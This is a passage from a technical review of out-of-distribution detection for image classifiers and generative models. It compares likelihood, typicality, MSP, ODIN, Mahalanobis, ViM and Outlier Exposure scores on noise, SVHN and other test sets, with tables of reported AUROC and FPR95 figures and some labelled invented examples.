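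The figures for Glow allow a similar estimate. A Glow model trained on SVHN encodes SVHN test images at 2.057 bits per value, so their entropy can't be much higher than that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits, about 0.33 more, because its training data doesn't match the test images. This mismatch would have to add at least 1.4 bits per value before the model rated SVHN images as less probable than CIFAR-10 photographs.

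Uniform noise with 256 possible levels has an entropy of 8 bits per value, so no model can encode it in fewer bits on average. Any model that needs about 3.5 bits per value for CIFAR-10 must therefore assign such noise a much lower probability, so rejecting it is not evidence that the model has learned what animals or vehicles look like. Rademacher noise has only two possible values, so its entropy is 1 bit per value. PixelCNN++ can adjust its next prediction when all earlier values in the image were extreme, which may be why it often assigns a higher probability to this noise than to a photograph.

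Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per value:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

A higher $S$ means the image is more likely to be OOD. With Glow, the correction raises the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 78.7% with PNG, 95.0% with FLIF and 97.4% with JPEG2000, while the AUROC on noise stays at 100%. The correction works less well for some other training sets. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) applied the PNG version to a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and the AUROC on SVHN fell from 17.9% to 7.7%.

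### Typicality

Another remedy is to reject images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compare the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $M$ images with the average $\hat H$ over the training images. They reject the batch if

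$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

where held-out training-type images determine $\epsilon$. In the Gaussian example, this test would reject both the narrow and the wide data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Batches help because small differences in likelihood add up across images, so a detector that scores one image at a time doesn't get this benefit. Bomatter and colleagues applied the test to single images and obtained an AUROC of 79.0% on SVHN. The images it ranked as most anomalous were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, which are in-distribution but have unusually high likelihoods.

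The test can't separate datasets whose likelihoods overlap. Even with 150 images per batch, it rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. It also could not reliably reject CIFAR images when Glow was trained on CelebA, because Glow gave those images almost the same likelihoods as faces.

Researchers also disagree about whether high likelihoods on SVHN mean that the model is wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, which is what typicality predicts. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that these failures don't by themselves prove that a model is miscalibrated. In a 2021 paper that Bomatter and colleagues discuss, Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blamed errors in the estimated densities. The answer depends partly on the true distribution. If a house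 number could never turn up in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give it zero density, and any high value would be an error. But even a perfect model could give house numbers a high density if they were possible but extremely rare.

Improving the density model may not improve detection in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained flows of various sizes on CelebA and found no strong link between a model's quality and how well it detected CIFAR-10.

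### Testing the noise behind an image

Bomatter and colleagues score images without using the likelihood. They use a flow to convert each image into a vector of 3,072 values, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image is in-distribution. One statistic measures how closely the values follow that distribution. Another is the standard deviation of their frequency spectrum divided by its mean, which is about 1 for independent values and higher when they form a pattern. The detector ranks each statistic against held-out in-distribution images and uses the higher rank as its score.

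Trained on CIFAR-10, this detector has an AUROC of 94.6% on SVHN. The same flow's likelihood gets 10.5%, and DoSE, which combines several parts of the likelihood, gets 80.2%. The flow therefore contains plenty of information that could separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, but the likelihood obscures it. Classifier features likewise contain information about SVHN that the MSP discards.

The method is weaker on faces, with an AUROC of 67.1% on CelebA. Large plain backgrounds remain visible in the converted vector, even for CIFAR-10 images, and can cause false alarms. Bomatter and colleagues did not report results on pure noise. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise, their detector's AUROC is 91%, compared with 100% for likelihood. Some of those photographs are only mildly noisy, so the figure is weak evidence about random pixels. It does show that a score that fixes the SVHN problem can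 do worse than likelihood on noisy images.

### How far the comparison applies to classifiers

A classifier does not compute a likelihood, and two images with very different densities can have the same MSP. Classifiers and density models could therefore rank noise and SVHN similarly for different reasons.

The size of the effect differs too: the AUROC on SVHN was 91.8% in the 2018 MSP baseline, against 15.8% with PixelCNN++.

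Shared local structure could still affect both kinds of model. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds that simpler images get higher estimated density across many independently trained networks, including when it estimates density from feature maps rather than from a standard flow. This makes it more plausible that a classifier's features also reflect simplicity, but the study ranks images by estimated density, not by class probability.

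Single-colour images are a reason to doubt that simplicity explains the MSP results. Density models assign them higher likelihoods than almost any other images. If simplicity raised a classifier's confidence in the same way, their MSP should be very high. But Müller and Hein found that such images produce small activations, which tend to lower the MSP.

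## When is noise harder to reject than natural images?

In 2017, Liang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and got seemingly contradictory results on Gaussian noise. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the MSP detector accepted 99.2% of the noise, which is worse than random guessing. Yet its AUROC on the same noise was 84.3%, higher than on any photographic set. Each cell in the table gives the MSP figure first, then the ODIN figure.

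| OOD set | OOD images accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 66.6 / 43.9 | 82.0 / 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 79.2 / 55.9 | 72.2 / 84.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 74.0 / 39.6 | 80.3 / 92.0 |
| LSUN, resized | 82.2 / 56.5 | 73.9 / 86.0 |
| iSUN | 82.7 / 57.3 | 72.8 / 85.6 |
| Uniform noise | 98.2 / 0.1 | 84.1 / 99.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.2 / 1.0 | 84.3 / 98.5 |

Noise is the hardest kind of image to reject with MSP when measured by FPR95, but the easiest when measured by AUROC. It is the easiest to reject with ODIN by both metrics.

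### One cluster of scores

Both MSP results could be true if, in a hypothetical case, every noise image got the same score and 16% of CIFAR-100 images scored lower.

- The AUROC is 84%, because a CIFAR-100 image outscores a noise image in 84% of pairs.
- The FPR95 is 100%. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images lies at their 5th percentile, below all the noise.
- Under the reversed definition, the FPR95 is 16%. Catching the noise requires a threshold just above its score, which also rejects the 16% of CIFAR-100 images that score lower.

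If the threshold moved from the 5th percentile to just above the 16th, this detector would reject all the noise instead of accepting all of it. It would also reject another 11% of the CIFAR-100 images.

Two more figures from Liang and colleagues make it possible to check this explanation. AUPR-In ranks the images from the highest score down. At each in-distribution image, it takes the share of images so far that are in-distribution, and it averages those shares. AUPR-Out does the same for OOD images, starting from the lowest score. With equal numbers of both kinds of image and tiny differences in score within the cluster, the example gives

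$$\text{AUPR-Out} = \int_0^1 \frac{r}{r+0.16}\,dr \approx 0.68$$

where $r$ is the share of the noise ranked so far. A similar calculation gives an AUPR-In of about 0.92.

| | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cluster | 84 | 100 | 92 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.3 | 99.2 | 90.2 | 70.9 |
| Uniform noise | 84.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 82.0 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 80.2 |

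The example matches the noise results closely, although only its AUROC was chosen to fit. The photographs have a similar AUROC but very different results on the other three measures, as one would expect if their scores were widely spread.

The Gaussian noise scores in the 2018 baseline of Hendrycks and colleagues also seemed clustered, but less tightly. If the scores had all been equal, rejecting the noise would have required rejecting 35.3% of CIFAR-100 images instead of the measured 54.3%.

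### Why noise scores cluster

ResNets and DenseNets usually compute each feature by averaging one channel of the last convolutional layer over all $n$ positions in the image:

$$h_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{ik}$$

In a noise image, the activations $f_{ik}$ at different positions come from nearly the same distribution, and they are nearly independent if the positions are far enough apart. Averaging over positions therefore cancels most of the differences between noise images. With 16 effectively independent positions, a feature's standard deviation would be a quarter of a single activation's. The logits are weighted sums of these features, so they also vary little.

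Photographs still differ from one another after averaging, because a wall or a wheel affects many neighbouring positions at once.

When noise scores cluster tightly, a small shift can change FPR95 greatly. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentile point on the in-distribution scale, moving the centre from the 3rd percentile to the 7th raises the share of noise the detector accepts from about 2% to about 98%. The AUROC falls only from 97% to 93%.

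The networks that Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes show a jump of this kind. With MSP, a WRN-40-4 trained on all 100 classes accepted 84.7% of the uniform noise and 77.2% of the Gaussian noise, while one trained on 80 classes accepted 99.7% of both. The two networks accepted similar shares of the photographs (67% to 80% with 100 classes, 68% to 81% with 80) and had almost the same accuracy. On all three networks trained on 80 classes, the detector accepted at least 98.5% of the noise but only 80% to 84% of the images from the 20 missing classes.

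The cluster also explains how ODIN can remove nearly all the errors at once. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature to 1 for both kinds of noise, which leaves the softmax unchanged, so the pixel shift alone cut the share of Gaussian noise accepted from 95.4% to 0.2%. If the shift raises the scores of CIFAR-100 images more than those of noise, the threshold also rises, and once the threshold is above the cluster, the detector rejects almost everything in the cluster.

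For photographs, the same tuning selected a temperature of 1,000, so no single setting was best for both. Even with ODIN, the WRN-40-4 trained on 80 classes accepted 48.6% of the uniform noise, about the same share as for the resized photographs.

Randomly drawn noise produces the cluster, but noise optimised against a classifier can receive high confidence from it, even without the extreme scaling in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) changed each value of uniform noise images by at most 0.01 and lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on them from 90.8% to 56.4%.

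### Variation between training runs

Ordinary training includes no noise images, so it doesn't determine what scores they should get. Two training runs with the same data and settings could produce equally accurate classifiers whose scores for noise images cluster in different places.

The table gives the mean AUROC with MSP reported in *Generalized ODIN* by Hsu, Shen and colleagues, with the standard deviation in brackets.

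| Classifier | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.0 (2.9) | 95.4 (0.7) | 88.1 (4.8) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 89.9 (10) | 85.9 (10) | 87.7 (2.4) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 48.0 (28) | 65.0 (22) | 78.1 (3.5) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 51.5 (1.8) | 69.0 (13) | 75.1 (2.5) |

Noise results vary far more than SVHN results in five of the eight comparisons. The exceptions are both kinds of noise on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and Gaussian noise on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where results were poor on average but fairly stable.

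On CIFAR-100, noise is harder to reject than SVHN on average, even by AUROC. The average AUROC for Gaussian noise is 48.0% here, while Liang and colleagues found 81.8% with the same type of DenseNet. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the two results could easily come from the same distribution of training runs.

FPR95 varied much less on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, but only because it was close to 100%. At the 95% setting, the detector rejected an average of 0.06% of the Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. The cluster of noise scores must have been above the 5th percentile of the CIFAR-100 scores in every run, but its position varied widely, and the AUROC varied with it.

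With Hsu and colleagues' version of ODIN, the cluster appears to have fallen on different sides of the threshold in different runs. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet rejected 33.3% of the Gaussian noise on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Three runs that rejected 100%, 0% and 0% would give this mean and, if the variance is calculated by dividing by three rather than two, this standard deviation. This is probably what happened, since Hsu and colleagues state that they used three runs for a related set of results. For uniform noise, the mean of 66.1% and standard deviation of 46 points fit two runs that rejected nearly everything and one that rejected almost nothing. On SVHN, the standard deviation was only 2.9 points.

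ResNet-34 was less extreme. It rejected 46.6% of the Gaussian noise on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so at least some of its runs must have rejected some of the noise images and accepted others.

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on noise and got almost perfect results on the same type of DenseNet. *Generalized ODIN* aims to detect OOD images without learning from them, so it probably didn't tune ODIN's settings on noise.

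### Training settings and choice of score

Changes to training can also affect AUROC on noise much more than on photographs. Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with a dropout rate of 0.7, randomly switching off 70% of the activations where they applied it. With MSP, the average AUROC rose from 51.5% to 87.1% on Gaussian noise and from 69.0% to 87.0% on uniform noise, but fell from 75.1% to 72.2% on SVHN. Both kinds of noise had been harder to reject than SVHN, and dropout made them easier, while accuracy changed only from 78.5% to 78.2%.

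Adversarial training can reverse the order in the other direction. It trains a classifier on images altered to increase its error, so that small changes to the pixels mislead it less. In 2020, Song and colleagues applied ODIN to a WRN-28-10 with and without such training, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set:

| OOD set | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
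| MNIST | 28.2% | 77.9% |
| VOC12 | 17.8% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet | 24.7% | 72.8% |
| Photographs from the internet | 30.3% | 70.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Uniform noise | 12.1% | 100.0% |

Detection became much worse on every set, but noise went from the easiest to detect to the hardest. Song and colleagues found that the features of CIFAR-10 and OOD images overlapped much more after adversarial training. This fits the general decline but does not explain why detection of noise declined most.

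Whether noise is harder to reject also depends on the network. On a DenseNet with ordinary training, ODIN accepted 53.3% of the uniform noise, a higher share than of any other set, but only 9.9% of the Gaussian noise. Outlier Exposure accepted no noise on the WRN-28-10, but on the DenseNet it accepted 99.5% of the Gaussian noise and 85.7% of the uniform noise, compared with 22% to 37% of the other sets.

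Even within one trained network, the choice of score can determine whether noise or SVHN is harder to reject. *Generalized ODIN* builds each logit as a ratio, $h_k(x)/g(x)$, with a separate numerator for each class and a shared denominator. Either part can serve as a detector score. In the Euclidean-distance version trained on CIFAR-100, the numerator gave an AUROC of 99.9% on Gaussian noise and 91.5% on SVHN, while the denominator gave 7.8% and 75.3%. The network therefore contained information that separates the noise from CIFAR-100 photographs, but the denominator usually ranked the noise as more familiar than those photographs.

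### Tiny ImageNet as the training set

Song and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. These are the shares of OOD images that two scores accepted at the 95% setting:

| OOD set | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VOC12 | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 88.7% | 67.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 0.0% |

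ODIN accepted all the noise but rejected every handwritten digit, so it had no general difficulty rejecting images unlike photographs. On the photographs, it did about as well as random guessing, which would accept 95%. The results for noise agree with the low AUROCs that Hendrycks and colleagues found for their Tiny ImageNet classifier in 2018.

A low threshold may be part of the reason, because it can let through noise that gets only moderate confidence. The same may be true for CIFAR-100 classifiers that accept SVHN.

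The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because some classifiers for ImageNet's thousand classes reject noise perfectly with plain MSP. *In or Out?* reports that the 95% setting corresponds to a top probability of only 38% for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so these networks can still accept noise that somewhat resembles one class.

### Blank and random images on ImageNet classifiers

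In 2023, *In or Out?* introduced 17 "OOD unit tests" for ImageNet detectors. Each test has 400 images of one simple synthetic type, with the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the 95% setting.

The paper pairs these tests with NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. Its authors checked every photograph by hand to make sure it shows no ImageNet class. The table gives results for a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on the standard thousand classes. The cosine score compares the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's average features. The last row is the average acceptance rate over the 64 NINCO classes.

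| Test images | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| White | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Grey | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Other single colours | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Rademacher noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| "SmN" (presumably smooth noise) | 0.8% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| "hor" (presumably horizontal stripes) | 60.5% | 98.0% | 87.5% | 27.5% |
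| NINCO photographs | 64.7% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 61.3% |

The four scores are within five percentage points of each other on photographs, but as far apart as possible on black images and Rademacher noise. With MSP, the black images and noise are much easier to reject than photographs, and with ViM or Mahalanobis they are much harder.

MSP fails one of the seven tests, labelled "hor". If the images in that test are stripes, they contain long edges and a regular texture, unlike random pixels or blank images. The classifier may have learned to use such edges and textures to recognize some of its classes.

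Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes, helped only partly. A ConvNeXt with this pretraining still accepted every black, white and grey image with both ViM and Mahalanobis. It accepted about 42% of the Rademacher noise and passed the other three tests. ViM was better than MSP on photographs with both pretrained ConvNeXts in the paper, so choosing between the two scores by their results on photographs would have favoured ViM despite these failures.

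A pretrained vision transformer did much better. With the Mahalanobis score, it accepted none of the images in these seven tests, and this kind of combination also gave the best average on NINCO. With ViM, the same transformer rejected every black image but accepted every white one and 46% of the grey ones, so a detector that rejects one kind of blank image may still accept another.

Across the whole study, ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models, while two cosine-based scores did so on only 7. *In or Out?* treats failures on black, white and grey images as a practical concern because a broken or covered camera could produce such images.

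Song and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector rejected all the noise, while the one on ConvNeXt accepted all the Rademacher images. Apart from the difference in networks, Song and colleagues used some OOD data to fit the detector's weights, whereas *In or Out?* used only the last hidden layer and fitted nothing to OOD images.

### How a distance score can accept a blank image

The Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the spread of the training features, and that spread can be very large when there are many features. With $d$ features, the average squared distance from a training image to its own class average is exactly $d$:

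$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

Suppose there are 1,000 features and each class average is half a standard deviation from the overall average in every direction. An image whose features lie at the overall average would have a squared distance of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 from every class. The average squared distance for training images is 1,000, so the detector would rank this image as more typical than nearly all of them, although it resembles no class in particular. A Gaussian density model assigns higher density to data near its centre for the same reason.

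ViM can fail even more directly. Its score is $\log\sum_k e^{l_k}-\alpha\lVert r\rVert$, where the constant $\alpha$ makes the average penalty $\alpha\lVert r\rVert$ on training images equal to their average top logit. The average score on training images is therefore the average of $-\log \mathrm{MSP}$, which is close to zero for a confident classifier.

If an image's features shrink towards the point where all logits are zero, the penalty also approaches zero, and the score approaches $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, far above the training average. In another invented example, an image has one logit of 15, 999 logits of 0 and a penalty of 15. The table shows the effect of shrinking its features by a given factor.

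| Factor | MSP | ViM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 3.20 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

As the features shrink, the MSP falls and the ViM score rises. This would produce the pattern in the ConvNeXt results, where MSP rejects every black image and ViM accepts them all. This explanation depends on the penalty shrinking as fast as the logits. ViM's designers instead expected OOD images to have a large feature component outside the usual subspace, and therefore a large penalty.

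Relative Mahalanobis needs a different explanation because it subtracts the distance to the overall average of the training features from the distance to the nearest class. An image near that average therefore gets no special advantage. But if an image departs from the training images in a direction along which the classes do not differ, both distances grow by about the same amount and the increase cancels out. Such an image could be far from all the training images and still get an ordinary score.

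These calculations show only how the scores could fail, because *In or Out?* does not report feature lengths for the test images. The best evidence that length matters is Müller and Hein's 2025 experiment, in which scaling all feature vectors to length 1 removed every unit-test failure of the Mahalanobis score on three models. The cosine results also suggest that length matters, because a cosine does not depend on it.

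Vision-language models such as CLIP can also work as classifiers. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a phrase such as "A photo of a ..." for each class. *In or Out?* tested two CLIP models this way, using cosine-based scores. For both, synthetic images were again easier to reject than photographs. They performed well on the synthetic unit tests but accepted between 67% and 80% of the NINCO photographs, which was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

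## Does training a classifier to reject noise help it reject natural images?

Training a network to reject noise barely helps it reject natural images, but training it to reject varied photographs usually helps it reject noise. The evidence comes from Outlier Exposure and similar methods, which train a network to reject one kind of OOD image, called outliers, and then test it on other kinds. If a classifier accepts noise and house numbers for the same reason, training it to reject one should also help it reject the other.

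### The Outlier Exposure loss

Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier and continued training it on its own images and the outliers together, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on an outlier. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if one class gets a probability of 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each. For images, the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a loss that differs from this one only by a constant.

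Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a classifier that minimised this loss perfectly would output:

$$p_k(x)=p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}$$

Here $p(i\mid x)$ is the probability that an image comes from the training classes rather than from the outliers. If a house number has a $p(i\mid x)$ of 0.001 and an ordinary ten-class classifier labels it "bird" with a probability of 0.9, then after perfect training "bird" would get 0.101. That is close to 0.1, the lowest that the highest class probability can be with ten classes.

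The formula applies only to images that could occur in the training set or the outlier set. For any other image, the output depends on how the network generalises, so the choice of outliers matters a lot.

### Noise as the outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the training images and using the noisy images as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD image. The researchers don't give figures for this attempt.

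Bitterwolf and colleagues report results for two similar tests. They trained two networks without class labels, one to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise and the other to tell them from copies with 10% of the pixels randomly changed. The table shows each network's AUROC on various OOD sets, including two large, varied photo collections, OpenImages and 80 Million Tiny Images.

| OOD set | Trained against uniform noise | Trained against altered copies |
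|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| SVHN | 71.2% | 55.1% |
| LSUN | 34.7% | 66.1% |
| CelebA | 35.1% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| OpenImages | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 41.2% | 52.2% |

The first network rejects uniform noise perfectly but does worse than chance on every other set except SVHN, and it fails even when the noise is blurred. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute such differences between test sets to random fluctuation, so its 71.2% on SVHN may not reflect even a small benefit.

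Rejecting noise was probably too easy. The loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the training data, which left little error to drive further learning. The network could have succeeded by measuring only how much neighbouring pixels differ, and that measure would not lead it to reject SVHN's house numbers.

Perfect training wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere in the space of possible images, so the ideal output is

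$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid i)+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the ratio of noise images to training images. This value rises whenever the density $p(x\mid i)$ rises, so a perfect noise detector ranks images exactly as a perfect density model would. In practice, the two can disagree completely about images that neither has seen in training. In the same experiments, PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of only 7.1% on SVHN.

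Noise also makes a poor outlier set because it is far from any photograph. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for two groups of points in a plane. When they trained it with 100 outliers drawn from a square 100 units wide, it remained overconfident in empty areas near the two groups. Drawing the 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide packed them more closely, and the classifier was then confident only where there were training points. An image made of 3,072 random pixel values has practically no chance of being close to a photograph. Lee and colleagues also found real photographs more useful than Gaussian noise as outliers for image classifiers.

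### Generated images

Lee and colleagues therefore tried to generate outliers close to the training images. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They added a term that rewards the generator for images on which the classifier's probabilities are nearly uniform. These two aims conflict, so the generator should produce images at the edge of the training distribution.

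With a 13-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this method cut the share of LSUN images accepted at the 95% setting from 86.0% to 60.9%. For an SVHN classifier, the share fell from 53.7% to 1.1%. In the conference version, Lee and colleagues (2018) report that generated outliers worked better overall than a real set such as SVHN, especially on images unlike those in the real set.

Hendrycks and colleagues got weaker results with the same code. They point out that Lee and colleagues trained and tuned a new network for each OOD set, whereas their own experiments used the default settings and one network for all sets. The averages below cover noise, SVHN and the other test sets. FPR95 here measures how often the detector rejects in-distribution images.

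| Training | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| With GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| With GAN images, then photographs | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images raised AUROC slightly but made FPR95 worse on CIFAR-10. Adding photographs improved every figure, and by much larger margins. GAN images look more like photographs than noise does, so some resemblance to photographs evidently isn't enough to make a good outlier set.

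### Varied photographs

For their main experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed, as the outliers for CIFAR classifiers. For Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, they used photographs from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out the standard 1,000. The outliers included no random noise, although the validation images used to choose $\lambda$ included uniform noise.

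The table gives FPR95 for plain MSP before and after this training, again as the share of in-distribution images rejected.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 12.1 | 72.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 9.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6 → 0.5 | 39.0 → 17.1 | 51.7 → 49.0 | 60.4 → 13.5 |
| Blobs | 16.2 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 12.1 | 79.4 → 0.0 | 73.7 → 0.1 |
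| SVHN | 28.8 → 4.8 | 69.3 → 42.9 | 52.3 → 0.4 | 19.9 → 0.0 |
| Similar photographs | 43.5 → 28.0 | 64.9 → 62.1 | 67.3 → 11.6 | 87.3 → 87.5 |

The similar photographs come from the other CIFAR dataset for the CIFAR classifiers, from other ImageNet classes for the Tiny ImageNet classifier, and from 69 kinds of scene not in its training data for the Places365 classifier.

Training with photographs made the CIFAR-10 classifier reject all three kinds of noise almost perfectly. It also helped the classifier reject SVHN images, but less completely. Before the training, the FPR95 for SVHN was twice that for Gaussian noise, and afterwards it was about seven times as high. On CIFAR-100, the gap between SVHN and Gaussian noise widened from 15 percentage points to 31.

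Tiny ImageNet is the exception, because SVHN became almost trivial to reject while the FPR95 stayed at 45.4% for Gaussian noise and 49.0% for Rademacher noise. The MSP score was part of the problem. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced it with the loss term for outliers, which is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's probabilities, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

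This score can separate images that have the same MSP. Suppose a 200-class classifier gives two images an MSP of 0.5. The first is a photograph that could show either of two classes, so each of those gets a probability of about 0.5, and each of the other 198 gets one in a million. The second is noise, and one class gets 0.5 while the other 199 share the rest equally. The cross-entropy is 13.7 for the photograph and 6.0 for the noise.

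The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead in 2022 and found a similar pattern. These are the shares of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting, before and after Outlier Exposure:

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 17.5 → 0.0 | 22.6 → 0.7 |
| Smoothed noise | 65.8 → 0.0 | 71.0 → 0.1 |
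| SVHN | 47.9 → 9.6 | 75.5 → 47.4 |
| The other CIFAR set | 60.4 → 54.1 | 80.6 → 84.6 |

Photographs don't always teach a network to reject noise, however: Song and colleagues' DenseNet still accepted nearly all the Gaussian noise after Outlier Exposure.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier. Detection improved on the hardest OOD images but became slightly worse on noise. The easier outliers must therefore have helped the classifier reject noise, and concentrating on images close to the training classes can lose some of that benefit.

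Changing the loss can improve the results further. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) replaced the cross-entropy on outliers with the sum of the absolute differences between each class probability and $1/K$. It also kept the classifier's average confidence on its own images close to its training accuracy. Compared with the original method, the average FPR95 over eight OOD sets fell from 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose from 98.4% to 99.6%. Classification accuracy was lower than the ordinary classifier's, at 73.1% instead of 75.7% on CIFAR-100.

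Papadopoulos and colleagues also applied the Gram-matrix detector to a CIFAR-100 ResNet trained this way. The detector accepted 12.8% of SVHN images, compared with 19.2% on an ordinary ResNet. The training therefore seems to change the network's features as well as its final probabilities.

### House numbers as the outliers

SVHN is a natural outlier set, but its images all show much the same thing. Bitterwolf and colleagues used it to train CIFAR classifiers with Outlier Exposure. The table shows the shares of OOD images accepted at the 95% setting before and after this training.

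| OOD set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.3 → 0.0 | 84.3 → 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 → 92.0 | 99.0 → 99.5 |
| Smoothed noise | 62.6 → 41.3 | 65.8 → 15.9 |
| LSUN | 52.7 → 54.3 | 80.0 → 81.3 |
| The other CIFAR set | 62.9 → 60.6 | 82.0 → 83.3 |
| OpenImages | 66.4 → 65.5 | 82.5 → 83.0 |

The classifiers learned to reject SVHN almost perfectly, but their results on other photographs hardly changed. Apart from SVHN, only smoothed noise became much easier to reject. SVHN's house numbers and smoothed noise may both lack fine detail, which could explain why learning to reject house numbers helped with smoothed noise but not with sharp noise.

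On CIFAR-10, the share of uniform noise accepted rose from 75.7% to 92.0%, even though the AUROC for detecting it improved from 87.7% to 91.3%. This again suggests that the scores are tightly clustered, with most of the noise just above the threshold.

Whether a network rejects noise also depends on which of its outputs is used as the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a single network both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to distinguish them from SVHN images. The network accepted all the uniform noise when the score was the output that separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but none when the score came from its class probabilities.

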